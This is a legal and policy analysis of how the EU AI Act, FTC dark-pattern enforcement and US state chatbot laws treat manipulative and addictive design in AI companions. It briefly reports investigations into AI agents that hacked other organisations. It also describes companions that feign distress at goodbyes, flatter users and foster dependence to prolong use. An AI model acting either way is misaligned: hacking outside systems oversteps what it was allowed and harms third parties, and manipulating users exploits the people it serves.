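Article 5(1)(b) also applies only to an AI system that has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour and that has caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it doesn't have to use a prohibited technique. An authority doesn't have to prove that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision because, the Commission explains, these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

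A case about children should therefore be easier to bring than one about adults. The Commission considers everyone under 18 particularly prone to forming attachments to AI systems and to addictive behaviour, and it recommends a precautionary approach where the potential harm is serious but uncertain. "Age" also covers older people, for example when a system targets them with scams because their cognitive abilities have declined. The social and economic category mainly covers lasting situations such as extreme poverty, but can include temporary ones such as unemployment or heavy debt.

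Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can experience it. That is a large omission for a law that might apply to AI companions. A widower who talks to an app every night after his wife's death would almost certainly count as vulnerable under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, but Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't protect him unless he also belonged to one of the groups it covers. He would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which can cover the exploitation of other weaknesses but has more conditions.

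The European Parliament's 2023 text, which Franklin and colleagues quote, included "known or predicted personality traits" among the vulnerabilities, but the final article leaves them out. The Parliament's broader wording could have covered a companion that worked out that a user was afraid of being abandoned and used that fear to keep the conversation going.

### The Commission's examples

The guidelines discuss several products that resemble the ones other laws call addictive. The Commission stresses that these examples are only indicative and that authorities must assess each case separately.

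| Example in the guidelines | Commission's view | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent | Example of psychological harm relevant to the ban | Addiction-like behaviour that may lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others |
| Companion with a human-like design that makes users more engaged | Outside the ban | No other manipulative practice likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency |
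| Well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous exercise | Banned, even if unintended | Some users will foreseeably follow the advice, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards |
| Therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | Outside the ban | Temporary discomfort, with greater long-term benefits |
| Game that uses AI to give each child unpredictable rewards and encourage compulsive play | Banned | Serious harm to sleep, health, schooling or social life |
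| AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges | Banned | Likely physical injury |
| Human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children | Example of harmful exploitation | Anxiety, dependency and damage to social development |

The two companions for adults could have almost the same design. Both imitate human emotion and make people use them more. They differ in whether serious harm or unhealthy dependency is reasonably likely, which a company may not know until thousands of people have used the product for months. Nebraska's list of features is much easier to apply before launch, but it would treat both companions alike if each used the illusion of human conversation to seek intimacy with minors.

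The Commission also says that addictive design in AI products may lead to anxiety and depression, which can in turn cause insomnia and other physical problems. But it treats pursuing engagement as legitimate if the company respects children's autonomy and safety and no significant harm follows. A company therefore does not breach the ban just by increasing use, even deliberately.

### Testing the ban on a slow harm

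The Act doesn't define "significant" harm. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how it builds up in context, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Brief and reversible effects count for less, unless they happen often. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial.

Anna, a hypothetical 34-year-old, starts talking to an AI companion for 20 minutes a day in January. By July she talks to it for three hours a day, sleeps five hours a night and no longer sees her two closest friends. When she says goodnight, the companion tells her how much it will miss her and asks one more question. Nobody at the company designed it to do this, but employees have seen in the logs that it keeps people talking.

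The significance test can handle Anna's case fairly well. Her isolation and lack of sleep have lasted for months, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots, points out that the Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) had objected early on that serious harm can build up without any single event crossing a threshold. It compared this with the law on violence between partners, which increasingly considers the whole relationship instead of isolated incidents. The preamble and the guidelines now allow a similar assessment of Anna's six months as a whole.

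Causation is a bigger problem, and it becomes harder to prove as the harm grows. In February an authority could connect one clinging goodbye message to ten extra minutes of conversation, but ten minutes isn't significant harm. By July the harm is serious, but Anna may also have lost her job or gone through a separation. The Commission excludes effects caused by outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. The company would also ask which decision the companion distorted, since Anna made a separate small choice to keep talking on each of about 180 evenings.

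Statistics could help, although less for Anna than for users as a group. Suppose a million adults use the companion and 2% of them become severely isolated within six months. Among similar adults who don't use it, the figure is 1.5%. If the two groups really are comparable, the companion accounts for 5,000 of the 20,000 cases:

share of cases due to the companion = (2% − 1.5%) ÷ 2% = 25%

On these figures alone, Anna would probably have become isolated anyway, so a case that depended on her would be weak. A case about the product would be much stronger, because 5,000 people are worse off. The Commission's guidelines seem to permit this approach. They treat the number of people affected as relevant to significance, and in the exercise example it is enough that "certain users" will foreseeably follow the advice. They don't settle whether an extra risk of 0.5% per user makes harm "reasonably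 likely". That risk would surely be enough if the harm were death, but this is less obvious for isolation.

The authority would also need a fair comparison. People already withdrawing from friends may be more likely to download a companion, so the difference between 2% and 1.5% could overstate the companion's effect. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly gave half of users the same companion without the clinging goodbyes. Usually only the company could run this experiment, and it has little reason to if the results might get its product banned.

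The company's safeguards could also matter. The Commission considers whether a provider took appropriate measures to prevent foreseeable harm, although Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention such measures. In practice, this makes a flat prohibition more like a duty of reasonable care. That is fair to a company that looked for signs of dependence in its users and responded to what it found. But an hourly reminder to take a break shouldn't count for much if the logs show that Anna and thousands of others dismiss it.

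### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The provisions on fines and supervision took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the bans. Companies had to comply during those six months, and the Commission says affected people could ask national courts for injunctions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, compared with €600 million under the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

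National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, were originally the main enforcers. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The 2026 amendments moved responsibility for many of the most important products to the AI Office, part of the Commission. Under *Article 75* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI systems in very large platforms and search engines. It would therefore handle a case against an assistant whose maker trained its own model, while a national authority would normally handle a case against a start-up's companion that runs on another company's model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to take up a case, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act and give reasons if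 it won't.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of the two manipulation bans unchanged but added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that the new bans have applied since 2 December with the same maximum fine. Neither requires an authority to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm in the individual case. A provider that never intended its system to produce such material is still in breach if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could leave out the harm test because they could describe the forbidden output precisely, which would be much harder for a conversation that makes someone dependent.

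No authority appears to have publicly brought a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by early December 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a different matter as the first enforcement test. The AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other organisations, and lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. There may be no manipulation cases partly because the enforcers were late getting ready. The preamble to the Omnibus acknowledges delays in setting up national governance, and the AI Office was still adding 38 people in July 2026, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Some companies may also have changed their products to avoid the ban, but no public record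 shows how many.

### Is the threshold too high?

Critics think the ban sounds strong but rarely applies because of its harm condition. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* suggested that a cynic might think the Commission cared more about the prohibitions' "rhetorical value than practical effect". It was discussing the 2021 draft, which was narrower than the final law. But *Manipulation and the AI Act* still expects significant harm to be hard to prove for chatbots, though it concludes that a chatbot that manipulated a man into such harm over time should be banned outright.

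The criticism is more serious because the Act may place few other restrictions on a companion that narrowly escapes the ban. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds it uncertain how the Act would classify these products. They might count as emotion-recognition systems, which the Act treats as high-risk, or regulators might focus on the underlying general-purpose model, which faces fewer restrictions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* doubts that companions would count as emotion-recognition systems, since the Act's category doesn't cover chatbots that pick up emotions from a conversation. The Act might then require little more of a text-only companion than telling users that they are talking to AI.

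The first argument for a high threshold is that a prohibition takes the system away from everyone, including satisfied users who could keep a feature if the law only required an off switch. In Anna's example, 980,000 of the million users did not become severely isolated, and many of them may value the companion. Their loss might be temporary, since the company could presumably bring the companion back without the clinging goodbyes. A lower threshold would also expose ordinary sales chatbots to fines of €35 million or more for pushy wording. The Commission points out that other laws still apply to less serious cases. Consumer law does not require significant harm, and product-safety law requires consumer products to be safe for mental as well as physical health.

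This defence gives a convincing reason to require serious harm, but it doesn't justify making that harm so hard to prove. The EU could keep the word "significant" and still help authorities prove causation, for example by requiring large companion providers to measure dependence among their users and share the results of their design experiments. An authority could then bring a case on behalf of the 5,000 people without having to reconstruct what happened on 180 of Anna's evenings.

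## Deception and unfairness: the FTC's dark-pattern cases

No US federal statute defines dark patterns in general. The FTC instead relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices, and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on online subscriptions. Its best-known dark-pattern cases, against Epic Games and Amazon, concerned charges that people had not knowingly agreed to, rather than how long they spent on a product.

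Congress deliberately kept section 5 general. The FTC (1980) recalled in a letter to two senators that legislators thought any list of unfair practices would soon be out of date or leave loopholes. A 1914 congressional report called listing them "an endless task". Nebraska has since run into the same problem with its list of design features.

### How the FTC proves deception

An FTC policy statement (1983) divides deception into three elements. Suppose a free social app sends users the notification "Someone from your school is looking at your profile" when nobody is.

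The FTC would first have to show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead, but not that it actually fooled a user. Next, it would consider how a reasonable consumer would understand the message, or a reasonable teenager if the app is aimed at teenagers. Companies aren't liable for outlandish misunderstandings. The FTC's example is the few people who might believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

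Finally, the false impression must be material, meaning it is likely to affect a person's choice of a product or conduct towards it. Opening an app seems to be such conduct, so the notification could be deceptive even though the app is free. The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing, so it wouldn't have to prove a separate loss.

The ban on deception can therefore protect people's time as well as their money, but only if something misleads them. An endless feed doesn't mislead anyone, and neither does a streak that really resets to zero. Leaving out information counts as deception only if the omission makes something else misleading. A company that advertised "a five-minute break" while its own data showed typical sessions of 50 minutes would risk a deception claim, but one that promised nothing about time probably wouldn't.

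The FTC considers the whole transaction rather than each sentence separately, which is useful against dark patterns because a checkout page can mislead shoppers even if every word on it is true. Accurate small print doesn't necessarily correct a false headline.

### Unfairness in three steps

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Under the U.S. Code, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

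In its 1980 letter, the FTC explained that substantial injury usually means lost money. Health and safety risks can also count, but emotional and other subjective harm ordinarily doesn't. A small loss can be substantial if enough people suffer it.

The second step reflects a preference for leaving choices to consumers. The FTC said it did not want to "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions", but would step in when a seller creates an obstacle to free choice or takes advantage of one. Its examples include a repairman who dismantles a furnace and refuses to reassemble it until the owner buys something, and sellers of fraudulent cures who exert undue influence over cancer patients.

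The last step is to weigh the injury against the practice's benefits to consumers, such as lower prices, and against the burdens of a remedy, such as extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

This test is narrower than the one the FTC used in the 1970s, when it relied on perceived violations of "public policy" and alarmed Congress, according to a 2003 speech on the FTC's website. The agency tied unfairness to injury in 1980, and Congress put the three steps into the statute in 1994. Public policy can still serve as evidence, but not as the main basis for a finding of unfairness. The FTC therefore couldn't call an algorithmic feed unfair just because New York and California restrict such feeds for minors. It would have to prove injury, which those states' attorneys general don't have to do.

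### Epic Games and the single button

Epic Games makes Fortnite, an online game in which players buy items such as costumes. In December 2022, the FTC alleged that the game's confusing and inconsistent button layout let a single press trigger a purchase, for example when a player was only trying to wake the game from sleep mode. The FTC also alleged that children could run up charges without a parent's involvement.

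According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, Epic made it difficult to get refunds. It put the refund button in a hard-to-find place under "Settings", and it locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their credit card companies, so they also lost access to purchases they had not disputed.

The FTC described these designs as tricks, but *Two Epic Cases from the FTC* explains that the agency's first count was for unfair billing, because Epic charged users without their express informed consent. The agency therefore didn't have to identify a false statement on the screen. The facts also fit the three steps well. The charges added up across many players, and people can't reasonably avoid a purchase they don't know they're making. A one-press purchase is convenient, but a confirmation screen would delay an intentional buyer by perhaps a second.

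Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds under an order that the FTC later made final. The order also bars Epic from using dark patterns to obtain consent to charges.

A separate settlement over children's privacy added a $275 million penalty, for a total of $520 million. It also prohibited Epic from turning on Fortnite's communication features without affirmative consent, according to Venable's *Ready, Aim, Fire* (2022). The FTC thus obtained what is in effect a default-off rule without any statute on addictive design, but the rule binds only Epic. Because Epic settled, no court decided whether the button layout was unlawful, and other companies have only the complaint and the order to show them what the FTC considers a dark pattern.

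### Amazon Prime and the road to cancellation

ROSCA is much more specific than section 5. It applies when a company treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, as with a free trial that turns into a subscription. The U.S. Code's *Negative option marketing on the Internet* (2021) requires an online seller to clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges.

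The FTC's case against Amazon covered both signing up for Prime and cancelling it. The agency alleged that confusing interfaces had led about 35 million consumers to enrol without knowing it (Willkie, 2025). The screens at issue included the page where shoppers chose a delivery option and the single-page checkout, according to *Amazon to pay $2.5bn over Prime sign-up and cancellation practices* (Dabo, 2025). Shoppers on those screens are trying to buy something else, and could easily mistake a button that starts a subscription for one that speeds up delivery.

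Amazon staff reportedly called the Prime cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement* describes several screens on which customers had to turn down offers and repeatedly confirm they wanted to leave. Internal documents also helped the FTC, which quotes one describing unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. This part of the law is easy to apply because it depends on the order of two events, not on anyone's state of mind. The court also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

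The jury trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. It also has to explain clearly how to join and leave Prime. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A spokesman told PBS that Amazon had "always followed the law" (*Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*).

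The refund fund comes to about $43 for each of the 35 million consumers, and the settlement capped automatic refunds at $51. Both sides could calculate these amounts from records of who had signed up, on which screen, and what they had paid.

### The cancellation rule and the cases of 2026

In 2024, the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have required sellers of any subscription to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. That restored the original 1973 rule, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. The old rule covers only plans such as book-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each shipment and bills customers who don't refuse it.

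The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with an advance notice, the earliest formal stage. In the notice, the agency offers no draft text and asks whether a new rule is necessary, as Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) points out. Comments were due by 13 April. Before any rule could take effect, the agency would still have to propose a text, take comments on it and adopt a final version.

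Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) criticises the 2024 rule for extending civil penalties to false claims unrelated to the subscription itself. This objection to the rule's breadth is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the duty to make cancelling easy.

Losing the rule did less damage than it might have, because ROSCA still requires a simple way to stop online charges. In September 2025, Chegg, which sells homework help, agreed to pay $7.5 million over its cancellation process, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC Announces Settlement with Education Technology Provider Over Subscription Cancellation Practices* (2025). But ROSCA doesn't specify how many screens a "simple" process can have, so companies have to work that out from settlements.

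Subscription cases continued into 2026. In June, the FTC sued Genesis Tech, alleging that it ran a network of companies that operated in Ukraine and processed payments through American affiliates. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026) reports that the network allegedly kept launching products under new corporate names to hide who was behind them. Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Continues Crackdown On Subscription Businesses* (2026) reports that the offers were free or cheap and allegedly obscured the automatic renewal.

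The complaint against JustAnswer, a website that sells answers from experts, is closer to an ordinary design dispute. The site told people they could get an answer for $1 or $5, but allegedly also signed them up for a monthly subscription. InfoLawGroup's *From JustAnswer to Instacart* adds that the company allegedly removed disclosures over time or made them less prominent. Successive versions of a page can be valuable evidence because they may show that a company abandoned a clearer design. The same article reports that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, settled for $60 million in December 2025 over claims that included "free delivery".

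### California's definition and its narrow use

State privacy laws do define dark patterns. California's Consumer Privacy Act defines one as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Colorado and Connecticut use almost the same words. The definition does not require that the interface mislead or injure anyone, and under California's regulations the company's intent is relevant but not decisive.

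The definition applies mainly to consent, though its wording is broad enough to cover an endless feed, which arguably impairs the choice to stop. If a company obtains someone's agreement through a dark pattern, the agreement doesn't count as consent to use that person's data. California's regulations also apply similar standards to how people make privacy requests.

Suppose a video app wants to sell a 15-year-old's personal data, which California forbids without the teenager's permission. The app shows a large "Accept all" button beside a small "More information" link, and puts the option to refuse on a second screen. Because refusing takes more steps than accepting, tapping "Accept all" wouldn't be valid consent, and the app couldn't sell the data. This rule wouldn't stop the app from playing videos to the teenager until 2 a.m., because it doesn't need consent to start the next video.

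The broad wording is workable because it is used narrowly. A regulator can compare the two paths by counting the steps in each. Judging whether a feed "substantially" impairs autonomy would be much harder, because no screen presents the choice to stop so that it can be compared with the choice to continue. The EU's bans on deceptive interfaces raise the same difficulty.

### Two hours of sleep and no money

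Daniel, a hypothetical 29-year-old, means to be asleep by eleven, but autoplay and an endless feed on a free video app keep him up until one. He sleeps five and a half hours instead of seven and a half. ROSCA doesn't apply because there is no charge, and a deception claim would fail unless the app had misled him, so the FTC's remaining option would be an unfairness claim.

The FTC could probably show a substantial injury by arguing that the app harms Daniel's health. He loses two hours of sleep a night, or 730 hours a year, and that harm is neither trivial nor merely emotional. Treating the lost time itself as the injury would be riskier. The agency could value each hour at, say, $15, for a total of $10,950 a year, but the company would answer that Daniel spent those hours watching videos he liked.

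The rule about small harms to many people helps less here than it does with money. A company that takes $2 from each of 10 million people has taken $20 million, but if an app keeps each of them awake six minutes longer, they lose a million hours of sleep a night in total and perhaps nobody's health is worse. The FTC would have to concentrate on people like Daniel and show that the design, rather than insomnia or stress, kept them awake.

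The hardest step is showing that Daniel could not reasonably have avoided the harm. He can put down the phone, set a timer or delete the app, and he knows each morning how late he stayed up, whereas Epic's customers lost money before they knew they had made a purchase. The FTC could reply that autoplay takes advantage of an obstacle to free choice, because it is hard to stop watching when tired. But in a note to its 1980 letter, the agency limited undue influence to "substantial coercive-like practices", and starting another video is far less coercive than refusing to reassemble a furnace.

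Better evidence could strengthen the FTC's case. Suppose the company had tested a midnight pause screen, found that it gave heavy users an extra hour of sleep, and learned from a survey that most of them wanted to keep it. If the company then dropped the screen because viewing time fell, the FTC could argue that it had knowingly kept an obstacle in place. The agency would also have a stronger case if the app kept turning its late-night notifications back on, or if Daniel were 12.

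The benefits may be easier to deal with if the FTC challenges only autoplay after midnight, not the whole app. The app entertains millions of people for free, and the FTC would lose if it had to show that they would be better off without it. But suppose late-night autoplay causes 50,000 of a million viewers to lose two hours of sleep and saves the other 950,000 only a tap. A pause screen would then inconvenience the larger group very little.

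On Daniel's facts alone, the case would probably fail at the second step. If the app had instead used a misleading button to enroll him in a $10 subscription, his bank statement would show the injury, he couldn't have avoided a charge he didn't know about, and the hidden charge would have no meaningful benefit to weigh against the injury.

The remedies also suit financial harm better, because a court can refund $10 but can't restore lost sleep. The FTC can seek civil penalties from companies that knowingly violate its rules, and a breach of ROSCA counts as a rule violation. A first breach of section 5 generally carries no penalty. Even if the FTC won Daniel's case, the likely result would be an order to change the design, with penalties only if the company disobeyed it. That order might still be more useful than a refund when a product harms people through habit.

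### What the FTC asked makers of AI companions

In September 2025, the FTC demanded that seven companies provide much of the information that a case like Daniel's would need. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, and said it was particularly interested in effects on children.

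The FTC's inquiry into "AI companions" defines the term so broadly that most AI assistants would fit it. The *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines a companion as a generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment.

Each company had to explain how it makes money from its companions, and whether it had linked revenue to measures of how much people use them. It also had to hand over plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors. The order covers features that were designed to increase use, did increase it, or were likely to. If a company knew that a companion's clingy replies to goodbyes kept people talking, it therefore had to report them even if nobody had planned them.

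The FTC also asked for monthly figures on the minutes people spend, broken down by age group. It requested the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles, not just an average. The upper percentiles matter because a typical user might chat for 12 minutes a day while one in twenty chats for more than four hours, and harm is most likely among the heavy users. New York's threshold for addictive feeds can miss these users.

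The FTC also asks what the companies know about harm. Its order counts "extended or excessive use" as a possible negative impact, and it requests research on how products affect the length of chats. It asks which safeguards a company considered and why it rejected any of them, so a company that had tested and abandoned a midnight pause, for example, should reveal that in its answers. For minors, the FTC requests internal data on when during the day they use the product.

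The companies had 45 days to respond, but such studies often take years (DLA Piper, 2025), and the FTC does not appear to have published a report as of early December 2026. When it does, it will generally present confidential business information in aggregated or anonymous form, so readers may not be able to match findings to individual companies.

In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to incidents in which AI agents hacked other websites, and does not mention AI companions. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into the safety of AI systems, which could therefore extend to how chatbots hold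 people's attention. The FTC has declined to give details.

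## Laws written for chatbots

The feed laws in New York and California don't cover most of what a chatbot does, because its replies are not media that users made or shared. Since 2025, states have passed separate laws about chatbot conversations. The first ones mainly require chatbots to disclose that they are software and to respond properly to talk of suicide. Several laws from 2026 also restrict what a chatbot may say to a child, such as pleading with the child not to leave. *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says such bills "seek to regulate loneliness".

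### Two definitions of a companion

New York enacted the first of these laws in May 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations or preferences to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these three with "and", so a chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their problems, but never raises their feelings first, seems to fall outside the law.

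The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed that October, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The chatbot must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. SB 243 does not require the chatbot to be marketed for emotional support, although a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), describes companions as systems marketed specifically for that purpose.

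The exemptions widen this difference. New York exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, while California exempts a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity and technical assistance. Suppose a woman uses a general-purpose AI assistant for spreadsheets during the day and talks to it about her divorce at night. In New York, its maker could claim the exemption based on how it designed and marketed the product. California's exemption would not apply because she doesn't use the assistant only for work, and if it remembers the divorce the following night, it probably counts as a companion.

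California also exempts video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

### Notices and crisis protocols

Both laws require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. In New York, operators must also tell every user that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. In California, operators must tell adults this only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, but they must always tell users they know to be minors and remind those users every three hours to take a break.

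New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California lets injured users sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Starting in July 2027, California also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

The notices deal with deception, which is a small part of the problem if people become attached to companions they know are software. California's first break reminder also comes so late that a 15-year-old who talks to a companion from 8 p.m. until 10:50 p.m. every evening would never see it.

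### The ban on unpredictable rewards that California dropped

SB 243 originally dealt with habit-forming design directly. The California State Assembly's July 2025 committee analysis, *SB 243*, describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". For example, a companion might send a new picture after three messages one day and after eleven the next. Because any message could bring the picture, the user always has a reason to send another, much like someone playing a slot machine.

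The same clause covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" and protected adults as well as children. The trade groups TechNet and CCIA opposed the bill at that stage. A marked-up text on the website of the news organisation CalMatters shows the clause replaced by the notice that a chatbot isn't human. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the version amended on 4 September, describes the notice instead of the clause, so the change was made by that date. The enacted law has no rule on rewards.

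The part about engagement was much too broad. It would have covered a chatbot that asks a student which step of a proof was unclear, because the question encourages a response, even though asking it is good teaching. The legislature could have kept the part about unpredictable rewards, which was narrow and which an investigator could have checked by reading the code that decides when to send a picture.

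### The conduct that Washington and Oregon name

Washington and Oregon enacted laws in March 2026 that do more than require notices, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques". The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) doesn't use that term but restricts some of the same conduct. In both states these rules protect only minors.

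| Conduct towards a minor | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Feigning distress, loneliness or abandonment when the user wants to leave | Named | Named, if the message is unsolicited |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the user needs to return often | Named | Not named |
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | Named | Not named |
| Praise and rewards | Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | Rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time |
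| Romance | Mimicking a romantic partnership | Simulating romantic interest |
| Dependence | Output designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | Simulating the chatbot's emotional dependence on the user |
| Encouraging secrecy from parents or other trusted adults | Named | Not named |
| Presenting spending as necessary to keep the relationship | Named | Not named |

Oregon revived California's abandoned idea, since its rule covers rewards "on a variable schedule or otherwise". But the rule applies only if the purpose of the rewards is to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent. An internal plan to lengthen chats would be good evidence of that purpose. If a companion often affirms users only because raters preferred warm replies during training, a user who sued would find the purpose harder to prove.

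Oregon's rule on goodbyes covers feigned distress regardless of its purpose. If a 14-year-old types "I have to go" and the companion replies that it will be lonely, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent that reply, whether someone wrote it into the instructions or the model picked it up in training. Oregon's rules on romance and emotional dependence appear only as examples of statements that would make a reasonable person believe they were talking to a human. A companion that says "I'm only software, but I need you" might therefore escape that part of the law, though the rule on goodbyes could still apply if the user was trying to leave.

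Washington's law has tests of both intention and effect. Its general wording tests effect, covering techniques "which cause" the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. But excessive praise counts only if it is "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use, and the item on isolation has similar wording. The item on feigned distress has no design requirement. A company could still argue that "which cause" adds a condition to all eight items, so the state would have to show that a chatbot's sad goodbye prolonged the relationship. The state could answer that the legislature listed these techniques because it had already decided that they have this effect. The state's reading seems better, since the list would be of little use if every item needed separate proof.

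Unlike the EU's AI Act, Washington's and Oregon's laws don't make harm part of the violation, though in Oregon only someone who has suffered a loss or other injury can sue. If Anna, the 34-year-old whose companion pleaded with her every night, were 15, a breach would be fairly simple to show in Washington, because nobody would have to prove how the companion had affected her over six months. At 34, she would be entitled only to the notices and the crisis protocol.

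Operators in both states must take "reasonable measures" rather than guarantee a result. An early draft, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225*, would have required operators there to prohibit the techniques outright. The weaker duty suits language models because no company can fully predict their replies. If an operator tests its model's replies to 10,000 goodbyes, finds three that pressure the user to stay, and retrains the model, it has probably complied.

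Washington's list also omits a chatbot's use of the first person, which Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, told the state's legislators is the most powerful technique (Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*). MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* criticises both states for failing to separate companions clearly from customer-service bots. Washington tried to do so by making the exemption for customer-service bots depend on whether the bot sustains a relationship and provokes emotional responses, but a patient, friendly support bot that remembers a customer might do both.

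### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York's second chatbot law is much stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, including the general-purpose assistants that the 2025 law largely leaves out. Under *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), a bot for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so an assistant that helps with spreadsheets but can also discuss divorce is not exempt.

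The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. Some concern plainly dangerous content: promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, producing sexually explicit material, and encouraging a child to keep secrets or avoid help. One covers output that puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The others restrict ordinary features of conversation:

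- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions;
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
- presenting output as the chatbot's personal opinion, or making emotional appeals;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- raising the user's emotions without being asked;
- using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago;
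- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature.

The attorney general can add further features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

For most of these items, an output "at any point" in an interaction is enough for a violation, regardless of intention or effect. The law has no general defence for a company that took reasonable measures, so the operator that found three clinging replies in 10,000 could be found in violation in New York. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000, so if a court counted each reply separately, the maximum would be $75,000. A court can also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

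The law also affects adults, because an operator may provide the restricted features only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. A user's own claim to be an adult doesn't count. An adult who declines the check would have to use a chatbot without memory of personal matters. Unlike the SAFE for Kids Act, this law gives parents no way to consent to a restricted feature.

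### The argument over memory and warmth

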